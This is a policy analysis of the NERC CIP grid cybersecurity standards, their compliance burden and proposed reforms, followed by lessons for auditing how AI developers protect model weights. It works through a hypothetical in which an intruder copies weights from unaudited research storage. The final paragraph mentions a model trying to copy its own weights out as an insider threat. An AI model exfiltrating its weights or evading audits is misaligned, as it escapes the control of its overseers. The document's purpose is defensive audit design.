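The best direct evidence comes from an interview study by Sahin and colleagues. Between May and July 2024, one researcher interviewed 22 American practitioners by video for about an hour each. The interviewees had worked with the standards for 15 years on average. The team recruited them as unpaid volunteers through LinkedIn, industry mailing lists and personal contacts. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into themes and largely agreed.

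Nineteen of the 22 had implemented the standards, 11 had helped draft them, 10 had worked as consultants and eight had been auditors. All eight auditors had also held at least one of the other roles.

| View | Participants, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The standards provide a valuable baseline | 22 |
| Preparing for an audit takes a great deal of time | 22 |
| Fines are essential | 17 |
| Some utilities pull staff from their regular work to prepare | 16 |
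| Some auditors lack knowledge of control systems | 16 |
| The standards tolerate no mistakes | 14 |
| Fines are too weak to make utilities comply | 12 |
| Preparation takes more effort than its security value justifies | 10 |

One consultant thought a company had spent "a good 2000 hours" gathering evidence, about a year's work for one person. Nine participants described mock audits. One participant plays a hostile auditor, then a friendly one who coaxes staff into saying too much. These rehearsals teach employees how to handle an auditor, which does little to help them stop an intruder. Six participants said utilities hire consultants to help prepare for audits or to cover daily work while staff prepare.

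Even so, these people do not want the standards abolished. Most want fines, and 12 think the existing fines are too weak. *NERC CIP compliance not sufficient to ensure bulk electric system security*, a 2013 article by Electricity Forum, reported similarly mixed views. In a survey by the security vendor Tripwire, 77% of more than 100 IT professionals called compliance essential and 70% said it was not enough on its own.

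The interviews are good evidence that audit preparation is a burden, but weaker evidence that it harms security. The researchers set out to find problems and did not measure any utility's defenses. The 12 people who didn't say that the burden of preparation outweighs its value may not have disagreed. The 16 who described staff being pulled away were referring to operations and maintenance work, some of which may have been unrelated to cybersecurity.

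### Hours and money

Federal agencies have to estimate how much paperwork their rules create. In February, FERC (2026) put the total for the CIP standards at 833,369 hours and $64.4 million a year.

| Standards | Organizations | Hours a year for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-003 | 1,579 | About 244 | 384,635 |
| CIP-002 and CIP-004 through CIP-011 | 400 | 600 | 240,000 |
| CIP-015 | 400 | 340 | 136,000 |
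| CIP-012 | 724 | 83 | 60,092 |
| CIP-013 | 400 | 30 | 12,000 |
| CIP-014 | 321 | 2 | 642 |

A utility subject to all of these would spend about 1,300 hours a year on paperwork, or $100,000 at the hourly rate FERC used. The national total equals about 400 full-time jobs.

In June, FERC (2026) published a lower total of 683,088 hours because its new table left out the 384,635 hours for CIP-003. The table also added 230,800 one-time hours for the virtualization standards. The CIP-003 hours still appear in the supporting statement that FERC (2026) prepared for the White House budget office. With those hours restored and the one-time work removed, the yearly total is about 837,000 hours, almost the same as in February.

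These figures look too low, at least for large utilities. A utility that tracks patches on 1,000 devices makes more than 10,000 checks a year. If it spent all 600 hours on patch records, it would have less than four minutes for each check and no time for the other eight standards. Software can do some of this work, but a person often has to sort security patches from ordinary ones, a task one interview participant called probably the industry's biggest waste of time.

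FERC does not seem to have looked at the estimates very closely either. The February notice described a July 2022 deadline as if it were still to come, and the supporting statement referred to eight Regional Entities, although there are six. No one commented on the estimates. Utilities may have seen little reason to, since a corrected number would not have changed what they had to do.

Tom Alrich's figures are far higher than FERC's. In *The Biggest Problem with NERC CIP*, Alrich (2017) wrote that utilities had spent "well into the billions of dollars" complying with versions 5 and 6, including staff time. Estimates he had received suggested that about half went to paperwork. Half of even $2 billion would equal more than 15 years of paperwork at FERC's rate. Alrich counted audit preparation and much of the work on self-reports, so the two estimates probably cover different things. He called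 his estimate very subjective because most compliance tasks mix paperwork with real protection.

Compliance takes a lot of work, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. Money may not be the main constraint. Sahin and colleagues put the size of the American power industry at nearly $500 billion, and even $1 billion a year spent on compliance would be about 0.2% of that. People who understand both security and control systems are harder to find. Eight of the participants described a shortage of workers, made worse by an aging workforce, and one recalled a poor town that required its utility's employees to live there and could not hire anyone.

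### Does compliance displace better work?

Alrich used a thought experiment to make the most careful case that compliance work takes effort away from security. Suppose the CIP standards disappear, but a utility keeps its compliance budget and has to spend it all on security. It ranks threats by potential impact, perhaps with phishing first, and works down the list until the money runs out.

Once the standards apply again, each requirement adds a new threat, the chance of violating it. Managers fear that a violation could bring a fine, damage the utility's reputation and complicate its next request to raise rates, so they pay for every requirement before anything else, and phishing falls from first place to about 44th.

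Alrich argued that even rules that address real threats can waste effort. Any sensible utility would patch its software, but without the rule it might not check every 35 days for updates from a vendor that has never released one. It could check less important software every three months and use the effort saved elsewhere. Lawfare has made a similar point about strict patching deadlines in general, warning that a company that met them might have no resources left for more critical risks.

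The recorded intrusions give this argument some support. Hackers used phishing emails to get into Wolf Creek's business network and the Ukrainian distribution companies, and Alrich noted that the CIP standards did not address phishing.

But a utility's own ranking of security priorities may not match what the public needs. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg note in *Beyond regulatory capture* that companies tend to ignore risks that are widely spread and far in the future. A utility bears the losses from a ransomware attack on its billing system, while most of the harm from a regional blackout falls on its customers and neighboring utilities. It could therefore reasonably put the billing system first if left to choose. The standards are meant to change such choices, so some of what a utility sees as effort taken away from security is their intended effect.

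A reader of Alrich's post objected that company policies and other laws create paperwork too, and that nearly all the CIP requirements correspond to ordinary areas of security. Alrich acknowledged that most utilities keep separate budgets for compliance and other security. He thought senior leaders still traded one off against the other, which is plausible but hard to observe.

Compliance work probably takes effort away from security at some utilities, given how many practitioners describe staff being pulled off security tasks. Nobody has recorded which tasks those utilities left undone or how much the tasks mattered, so the size of the effect is unknown.

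Some audit work also improves security directly. The utility that agreed to pay $301,000 in 2019 found its serious patching failure while preparing for an audit.

### Would utilities be more secure without the standards?

Alrich's thought experiment cannot show whether compliance work takes effort away from security, because he assumed that the utility would keep the money it spends on compliance. He conceded in a footnote that it would not, and he was arguing for less prescriptive standards rather than for repeal.

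Suppose a utility spends $3 million a year on compliance, half of it on paperwork. That leaves $1.5 million for protection. If Congress repealed the mandate and the utility kept spending $3 million, it could double its spending on protection. If it cut the budget to $1 million, it would spend a third less on protection than before, and would be less secure unless each dollar bought at least 1.5 times as much security.

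| Budget after repeal | If each dollar buys as much security as before | If each dollar buys twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | More secure | More secure |
| $2 million | More secure | More secure |
| $1 million | Less secure | More secure |
| $500,000 | Less secure | Less secure |

The answer therefore depends on how far budgets would fall and how well utilities would spend what remained. Nobody seems to have published data on utilities' security budgets and staff before and after 2008, so the available evidence is indirect. Steve Applegate recalled almost no security in the mid-2000s, and in NERC's 2008 survey most organizations named no critical assets. Budgets might not fall to that level today, because utilities know more about the threat and already own the equipment.

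*Regulation and Power Grid Resilience*, a project description from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, noted that there was "no consensus" on whether the standards worked. The project sought the views of technical experts, compliance officers and regulators inside and outside the United States, and promised them confidentiality. Two of its researchers, Clark-Ginsberg and Slayton, found in a study published in 2019 that the standards had reduced many risks but had also created new ones.

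Compliance could create a new risk. Some small power plants can restart the grid after a blackout, and a participant in the 2024 interviews warned that the cost of complying could put them out of business. Joe Weiss similarly claimed that some plants had stopped offering this restart service.

Compliance work may also have produced some of the experts that utilities now lack. Engineers and office IT staff started with very different habits. H-Diplo/RJISSF's *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* explains that engineers could regard a control computer as safer without a password, because nobody would be locked out in an emergency. They planned maintenance months or years ahead, while IT staff relied on rapid patching. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue that people create expertise through the politics of regulation, rather than already having it when they arrive. According to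 Sahin and colleagues, research on how regulators and utilities jointly implemented the CIP standards found that the process helped bring engineers and IT staff closer. If so, not every hour spent on compliance is lost to security.

Comparisons with less regulated companies also favor the mandate, though only weakly. State and local agencies regulate electricity distribution, and they have traditionally cared more about prices and reliability than national security. Littleton, a distribution utility, left a known flaw unfixed for months, and Robert M. Lee knew of small cooperatives and gas pipelines that had not attempted even basic security measures. But small utilities also have less money, which may explain some of their weaker security.

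Oil and gas pipelines had no mandatory federal cybersecurity rules until after May 2021, when a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its 5,500-mile system for nearly a week. One failure cannot show how well the average pipeline company protected itself. Industries also differ in more than their rules, and *An Improvised Patchwork*, a comparison of cybersecurity policy across several sectors, found that competition within an industry affects how well a policy works.

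*Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) points out that many of the technical controls in voluntary international standards match the CIP requirements. It argues that the mandate adds a compliance burden and scheduled audits, which impose a discipline that voluntary standards do not. The burden that critics complain about may therefore be part of why the rules work.

On this evidence, utilities as a whole are unlikely to have been more secure without the mandate. Even Alrich wrote, in *How can we effectively regulate grid security?*, that the standards had "undoubtedly" helped make the grid much more secure, although he feared they might come to do more harm than good. It is much more plausible that better-designed standards would produce more security for the same money.

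### Proposed reforms

Twelve of the participants wanted simpler ways to gather evidence, much of which utilities still keep in spreadsheets and Word documents. Sahin and colleagues recommend more automation. One product, NP-View, helps utilities check their electronic security perimeters. Cost and proprietary restrictions have limited the use of such tools, so the researchers suggest shared open-source ones. One author works at Dragos, which sells security software to utilities, but the case for automation doesn't depend on that company.

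Automation could backfire if the rules stayed the same. An auditor who now samples 30 devices could see the patch history of all 1,000, and the utility would have to explain every late patch as a violation. A participant complained that a utility is noncompliant even if it gets 99.9% of its patches right, and software would find the other 0.1% every time. A tool that can log in to every device would also be a valuable target for an intruder.

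Regulators could avoid the extra paperwork by tolerating a few lapses. *How to Bake Cybersecurity Regulations* (Daniels, 2023) lists avoiding "zero-tolerance for failure" among the principles of good cyber rules, and ten participants wanted auditors to judge a utility's security as a whole instead of penalizing small mistakes. For example, a utility might pass if it patched 99% of its devices on time, patched the rest within another month and had no late patches on devices that outsiders could reach. Without that last condition, a utility could pass even if it was late to patch a firewall that an intruder could exploit.

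Twelve participants also saw promise in risk-based audits, which concentrate on the equipment whose loss would do the most damage. NERC already uses risk to decide what to audit, but these participants wanted auditors to consider it when judging evidence too. That requires auditors who understand control systems, and 16 participants said some auditors do not. An auditor who can't judge the risk has to trust the utility, which has an interest in calling the risk low. Auditors would therefore need better training first, and Sahin and colleagues suggest teaching them cyber-informed engineering, an approach that Idaho National Laboratory promotes.

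The most popular change to the audits themselves, with 14 supporters, would give utilities more time between audits if they did well in the last one. This would reward good work and free auditors to visit weaker utilities. But it would also remove the deadline that leads many utilities to look for their own violations, and a good result four years ago is weak evidence about a utility that has since lost its best engineer. Short, unannounced checks between audits would reduce this danger. Regulators could also base the longer interval on both the utility's records and a test of its defenses.

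Thirteen participants wanted more time for routine tasks such as patching, updating records of how systems are set up, and reviewing logs. This would save work, but it has the clearest security drawback. The patching rule already allows a flaw to stay open for about 70 days. Allowing 90 days for each step instead of 35 would raise that to about 180. Alrich, despite his complaints about the rule, agreed that patching every 35 days is safer than patching every three months.

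More flexible standards would let each utility decide where speed matters. Alrich's model was the CIP requirement on malicious software, which requires utilities to deter, detect or prevent it but lets them choose how. The Transportation Security Administration issued a more flexible version of its pipeline rules in July 2022, after companies complained that the first was too prescriptive. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity Regulation* objected that officials called the new rule "performance-based" even though it had no criteria for measuring performance. Under a flexible rule without such criteria, utilities may simply end up writing long explanations of why their plans are adequate instead of keeping records of patches.

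### A study that could settle the question

Researchers would first need to know how staff spend their time. Employees at a random sample of utilities could record their work during several randomly chosen weeks, including weeks just before an audit. For each task, they would say whether they would still do it if no auditor would see the result. This would produce a better estimate of the paperwork than FERC's or Alrich's, especially if someone outside the utility also classified a sample of the tasks.

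An experiment could then test for displacement. Regulators would randomly assign utilities that are due for an audit to three groups:

1. The first group has an ordinary audit.
2. The second has a lighter audit, with automated evidence and some tolerance for small lapses, and must give the hours it saves to its security team.
3. The third has the same lighter audit but can use the hours however it likes.

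Before the change and two years after it, outside testers would try to reach equipment that can operate the grid and would time how long staff took to notice a planted account. If the second group improved more than the first, ordinary audits were taking time away from better work. If the second group improved and the third did not, utilities had better uses for the time but did not choose them. If both groups with lighter audits got worse, the ordinary audits had been finding or preventing real problems.

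The experiment would need to be large. Suppose testers can reach the equipment at 50% of utilities after ordinary audits and at 30% after lighter ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 90 utilities in each group, or 270 of the roughly 400 that FERC expects to need internal monitoring. With 30 in each group, they would miss the difference nearly two times in three. Testing more sites at each utility would help, but less than adding the same number of sites at other utilities, because sites with the same owner tend to share weaknesses.

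The impact ratings allow a partial test of whether the standards improve security, since regulators could not responsibly suspend the standards to find out. A substation with four 230 kV lines rates low, while one with five that connects to at least three other substations rates medium and faces stricter rules. The two are about equally important to the grid, and the utility can't easily choose which rating it gets. Testers could compare many such pairs, with the same company owning both substations in each pair, to see whether the stricter rules make substations harder to break into.

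If the medium-rated substations did no better, the extra requirements would be hard to defend, unless the company had applied the same protections everywhere. To check for that, the researchers would have to ask when and why the company introduced each protection. The comparison also could not show how either kind of substation would fare without any rules. For that, researchers could test the same companies' local distribution substations, which the standards exclude, but utilities may protect those less simply because they matter less to the grid.

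## What the grid's experience means for auditing the protection of AI model weights

A thief who copied the weights of a developer's best AI model could run it, train away its safeguards and avoid paying the hundreds of millions of dollars that training cost. If the developer says that a foreign intelligence service could not steal the weights, someone independent should check that claim. The grid's auditors have long experience of a similar job.

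### Security levels that outsiders cannot verify

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. They defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professional hackers making a moderate effort
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders
- **SL4:** routine operations by the most capable state hackers
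- **SL5:** those same hackers' top-priority operations

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attack to the work of 1,000 experts for years with up to $1 billion. The task force behind the draft consulted security staff at leading developers. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which suggests it does not think any of them has reached it yet.

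Developers do not publish which of RAND's security levels they meet, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues wrote in *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) that regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with RAND's levels or other AI security standards. They warned that compliance could become "a box-checking exercise". Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI developers and would gain from more auditing. But existing laws already depend on someone being able to verify compliance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined required security measures such as protecting weights.

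*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) grades audits on a four-level scale by how much confidence they justify. The best current audits of AI companies reach only the lowest level, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. If a developer claimed SL5 today, an auditor could not confirm it with much confidence.

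### Proposals for a NERC for AI

In June 2026, Google proposed an industry-funded regulator for the most advanced AI, supervised by a federal agency, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). It listed NERC first among the models for this regulator. Google argued that such a body could pay market salaries, employ people with security clearances and keep up with the technology. The regulator's board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) described the audits the regulator would verify as voluntary, whereas a utility can't refuse a CIP audit.

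Christopher Covino had already made the comparison with NERC in CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*. He thought Congress would accept supervised self-regulation more readily than a conventional regulator. He took seriously the worry that developers would capture the self-regulatory body and write lax standards, and he wanted a technically competent agency to oversee it and civil society to have a say.

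Other proposals are modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published one on July 14, 2026. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. According to Lawfare, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could provide a starting point, but it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The Cato Institute (2026) thought the FINRA model could offer a "balanced and adaptive" approach to AI, in which accredited evaluators would test models before release, monitor them afterward and audit whether developers follow required risk-management practices.

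The grid's record gives reason to doubt that such a body would deliver the "nimble and informed decision-making" Google expects. The rule on monitoring inside utilities' networks took years, mostly because of FERC's reviews and the time utilities were given to comply, so an AI regulator would need deadlines for both.

NERC's voting rules would also work badly in a small industry. If five developers each had one vote and a standard needed two-thirds of the vote to pass, any two could block it.

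NERC is already extending its oversight to some AI data centers through its 2026 plan to register large computing loads. The plan addresses grid reliability, because a large data center that suddenly stops drawing power can disturb the grid. It does not cover who can copy the model weights stored there.

### Who chooses the auditor

A utility's location largely determines which Regional Entity audits it, so it can't shop for a lenient one. That is worth copying, but a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would do the opposite. Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026.

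Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Weights that are easy to steal might not count as an imminent risk, so evaluators might not have to report the weakness by that deadline.

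Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July, includes requirements for evaluators, but Hashim thought Anthropic's draft had better provisions on developers' own security.

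There is a case for starting without licenses, because few people can do this work and a slow licensing system could leave developers with no evaluator. But the government would depend heavily on whoever the developer hired. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the evaluator might be the government's only eyes inside the company.

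The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's published policy. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) had suggested exploring licenses, having agencies rate evaluators, and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. Randomly assigning evaluators from a list of qualified ones and paying them from a common fund would come closest to the grid's arrangement.

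### Three copies of the same weights

The first CIP standards let utilities decide which of their assets were critical, and most named none. The draft SL5 standard gives developers a similar choice. It protects "covered models", but each developer sets the capability threshold for coverage. The developer's own security chief or site security manager would also accredit its facilities.

A developer can make the same mistake about places. In a hypothetical case, the weights of its best model take up one terabyte, and the developer keeps copies in three places.

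| Place | Purpose | Who can read the weights | Developer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Making the model | 40 engineers, each needing a colleague's approval | Critical |
| Inference fleet | Running the model for customers | Operations staff and the server software | Ordinary |
| Researchers' storage | Experiments | 300 researchers with a password | Ordinary |

The developer rates only the training cluster as critical, and the auditor accepts that scope. The auditor picks 30 of the 40 engineers and finds a proper approval for each. A technician shows that the firewall blocks unapproved traffic, and the patch records are in order. The developer passes the audit, and every statement in the report is true.

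Meanwhile, an intruder has stolen a researcher's password from a contractor's laptop. The intruder opens the researchers' storage, copies the weights to an office server and sends them out of the company at 100 megabits per second, which takes about 22 hours. A company that moves large datasets every day might not notice, and none of the controls the auditor checked has failed.

The third copy in this example is realistic. The speaker in *Security* said developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though he expected them to move the weights into data centers.

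Splitting a power plant's controls can limit the damage from one break-in, but every copy of a model's weights is the whole model, so storing copies in more places gives attackers more chances to steal it. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 1% at the training cluster, 5% at the inference fleet and 10% at the researchers' storage. If the risks are independent, the chance of theft from at least one of them is about 15.4% a year. Making the cluster perfectly secure would lower it only to 14.5%.

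Fixed criteria for what counts as critical, which the grid adopted later, would stop a developer from deciding for itself to leave weight storage out of the audit. But CIP-002's criteria depend mostly on size, and a small research server can hold the same weights as a huge cluster. Access would be a better criterion, so the audit would cover any machine that can read the weights, release the key that decrypts them, or give someone permission to do either.

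The draft SL5 standard comes close to this for the models it covers. It puts training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals inside "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building or site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends keeping weights in a few physical locations, with security that another party can verify.

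An auditor could start from the weights instead of the developer's list of systems. They would trace every copy made since training ended, compare those copies with the records of who used the decryption keys, and search the company's storage for unlisted copies. The auditor could also ask to log in as an ordinary researcher and try to open the weights.

Even a complete search for weights would miss the know-how behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that someone can pass some of it on in a short conversation. An audit of weights should not be presented as covering this knowledge.

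### Evidence and rules

Grid auditors mostly examine records, often for a small sample of devices. Google's proposal would rely even more on documents, giving auditors predefined sets of them, such as model cards, the summaries that developers publish about their models. A model card is unlikely to show who can copy the weights.

Google wants standard documents partly to keep trade secrets from leaking. That concern is reasonable, since an auditor's laptop full of network diagrams would be valuable to a spy. But Gekker and colleagues argue that secrecy should not limit what auditors examine at high-risk companies. They suggest using auditors with security clearances and setting strict rules for handling data. They also want auditors to test how protections work in practice as well as read about them.

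Checking a small sample is a poor way to audit the protection of model weights, because a thief needs to find only one forgotten copy. Unlike many old relays on the grid, most of a developer's systems can report their own settings. The auditor could therefore request the full list of accounts, permissions and key uses, and sample it only to check its accuracy.

Rules for protecting model weights involve the same choice between precision and flexibility as the CIP standards. Precise rules go out of date, as the password rule did, and a company can satisfy flexible ones with a plan that achieves little. The best precise rules would be those a developer could satisfy only by making theft harder.

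The draft SL5 standard requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that an intruder who has defeated every other protection still cannot take the weights out quickly. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte would take about 93 days. The limit works like the heat-activated switch that protects a transformer from an intruder already on the network. An auditor can measure the limit in an afternoon.

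But if engineers compress the model to a quarter of its size, copying it takes 23 days instead of 93. A rule that set a minimum copying time would therefore stay effective longer than one that capped the transfer speed. Either rule could be expensive, because larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. The drafters acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible.

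### Reporting faults and publishing results

On the grid, regulators close most self-reported violations without a fine, which encourages utilities to admit mistakes but leaves regulators dependent on the utility's account. Google would let a developer respond to an auditor's findings, with a plan to correct them, before the report is final. That could get faults fixed quickly, but it could also produce a clean report on a developer that had left its weights exposed for eight months. The report should keep each fault on record, with the dates it began and ended, as a compliance exception does for a utility.

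Leniency makes sense for a late patch on a machine that can't reach the weights, but less so when a developer has hidden an unlisted copy or ignored the same fault twice. Duke's reported fine was tiny compared with its revenue, whereas Anthropic's framework would scale penalties with a company's global revenue. The framework lists skipping evaluations, failing to publish a safety framework and failing to report incidents as grounds for those penalties, but not weak security.

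Anthropic also proposes that developers report a theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it. Utilities must report a serious incident within one hour, but neither deadline helps if nobody notices the theft. Developers could at least keep summaries of their outgoing traffic for several years.

The proposals differ on what the public should see. Google wants final audit reports to go to the regulator in confidence, much as NERC's notices about security violations now do. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would publish their reviews of a developer's risk reports, without confidential details.

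FERC's main argument for secrecy is that naming a utility might help an attacker choose among more than a thousand companies. This argument is weaker for AI developers, because foreign intelligence services already know the leading ones. Publishing anonymous totals, as NERC does, would not work for AI developers, because readers could often guess which of a handful of companies had failed.

A regulator should keep confidential how an attacker could reach the weights. It could still publish the developer's name, the security level the developer claimed, who ran the test and whether the testers reached the weights. If they did, the regulator could wait to publish until the developer had fixed the weakness they used and passed a second test. If the developer missed the repair deadline, the regulator could publish the failure without the technical details.

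### Staged attacks

None of the CIP standards requires a utility to let skilled testers try to break in. This would be the worst omission to copy in audits of model weight protection, because the claim being audited is that a determined attacker would fail.

Anthropic's framework would require developers to run regular penetration tests, which are staged break-ins, and report the categories of findings and progress on repairs to the government. Developers who run their own tests can choose lenient testers or exclude the researchers' storage. For now, the framework supports only trials of government-run tests. Gekker and colleagues go further and recommend tests led by governments, which can draw on intelligence about real attackers. They also point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at each operating reactor site.

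This is affordable because there are few developers. Testing eight of them twice a year would take 16 tests, fewer than the roughly 18 mock attacks a year at American nuclear plants. In each location, the developer could place a file of random numbers, the same size as the model and behind the same protections, and testers would try to get that file out instead of the real weights.

A test could interrupt service for customers, and anyone who obtained the results could use them to help steal the weights. A developer could also pass a test by a team much weaker than the attacker that SL5 describes. The test report should include the number of testers, how long they had and what access they had, so that readers don't take a two-week test by six people as proof that the developer could stop a foreign government.

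### Measuring success

A low number of reported incidents is weak evidence that the grid is secure, and it would be even weaker evidence that model weights are. Suppose ten developers report no thefts for three years. Even if they would have noticed every theft, each developer's yearly chance of a theft could still be as high as about 10%. If they would have noticed only one theft in ten, regulators could learn almost nothing from the clean record.

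Regulators would learn more from the share of tests in which the dummy file got out and from how long security staff took to notice. They should also occasionally have two teams assess the same developer separately, to see whether their findings agree. Gekker and colleagues call for this kind of research, and for research on whether developers that score well have fewer incidents, which will be hard to establish with so few developers and known thefts.

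### Limits of the comparison

A blackout is obvious, and crews can repair it. When someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the originals stay on the developer's computers, so nothing appears to be missing, and the developer can't get the copy back. A utility that finds hackers after 300 days may still be in time to prevent a blackout, but a developer is too late if it finds them even an hour after the last file has left. Prevention and immediate detection therefore matter more for weights than for the grid, and recovery plans matter less.

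AI developers also change their systems much faster than utilities do. A utility may keep a relay for decades, while a developer can add a data center or move its weights within a month, so an audit every three years would be nearly useless. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, with continuous monitoring between the deeper reviews. In the three-copy example, a new copy of the weights in an unlisted place would void the passing result.

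Regulators have often made allowances for small utilities with no security staff. They have less reason to be lenient about cost with the leading AI developers, which have money and skilled engineers. Some gaps will still take years to close. Thiergart and colleagues note that current AI chips lack some of the protections SL5 calls for, and that private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help.

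AI developers also compete more directly than utilities do. Most utilities serve separate territories and lose little by warning each other about an attack, but an AI developer that admits a break-in may lose customers to the rival it warns. Gekker and colleagues propose a center for sharing threat information, like those in other industries, and acknowledge that antitrust law and fear of liability could hinder this.

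Finally, a model may try to copy its own weights out of the company. The draft SL5 standard treats such a model as a kind of insider, though it does not yet include measures designed specifically for this threat. The CIP standards have no equivalent because grid equipment can't act as an insider. Auditors would need to list the developer's AI agents alongside its employees and check what each can read, copy and send.
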